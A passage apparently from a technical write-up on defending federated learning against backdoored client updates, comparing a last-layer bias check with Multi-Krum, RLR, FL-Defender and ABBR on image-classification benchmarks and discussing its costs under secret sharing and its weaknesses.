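| CIFAR-10, AlexNet-style | 91.0% | 8.3% | 79.5% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 43.2% | 12.4% | 85.1% | 77.9% |
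| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-style | 100% | 0.7% | 93.4% | 92.2% |

Multi-Krum, which compares whole updates, left attack success at 99.8%, 47.7% and 99.5% in the same tests.

For 50 clients, the server would examine 500 numbers instead of 27 million, and would not have to compare clients in pairs. Two servers working on secret shares would need perhaps a few thousand comparisons, which should take seconds. They could then average the accepted updates by simple addition. This approach would be much faster than ABBR and would not require an FPGA or any other trusted hardware.

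The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 probably comes from rejecting too many clients. As published, the rule accepts a client only if its smallest change ranks in the top quarter of all clients' smallest changes, so it accepts at most three clients out of ten. Averaging so few updates also makes it easier to trace information in the new model back to a client.

The method is less reliable when clients' data differ. Wilkerson and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits from 3,383 clients, with 33 taking part in each round. The attack success rate was 0.84% when 10% of clients were malicious and 98.7% when 30% were. Combining the method with an existing defence called RLR reduced the 98.7% to 1.5%. When too few clients agree on the direction of a parameter's change, RLR reverses that change. It therefore has to check the sign of every parameter in every accepted update, which is quick on readable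 numbers but slow on secret shares.

Ye and colleagues found a similar weakness in FL-Defender, which also uses only the last layer. When clients had different proportions of each class, FL-Defender left backdoor accuracy above 95%, because those proportions affect the last layer as much as a backdoor does. The ten biases can therefore reveal which classes a client has, so the servers should keep even those hidden.

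An attacker who knows which parameters the server checks can also leave those unchanged and put the backdoor in others. In one network that Zhuang and colleagues studied, the backdoor depended on the weights of a single layer, which a check of the last layer's biases would not examine. ABBR's random projection is harder to evade, because every parameter affects the shortened update and attackers cannot know the projection in advance. Like FLAME, ABBR is still vulnerable to attacks on a few layers, but the servers could project each layer separately and compare the results.
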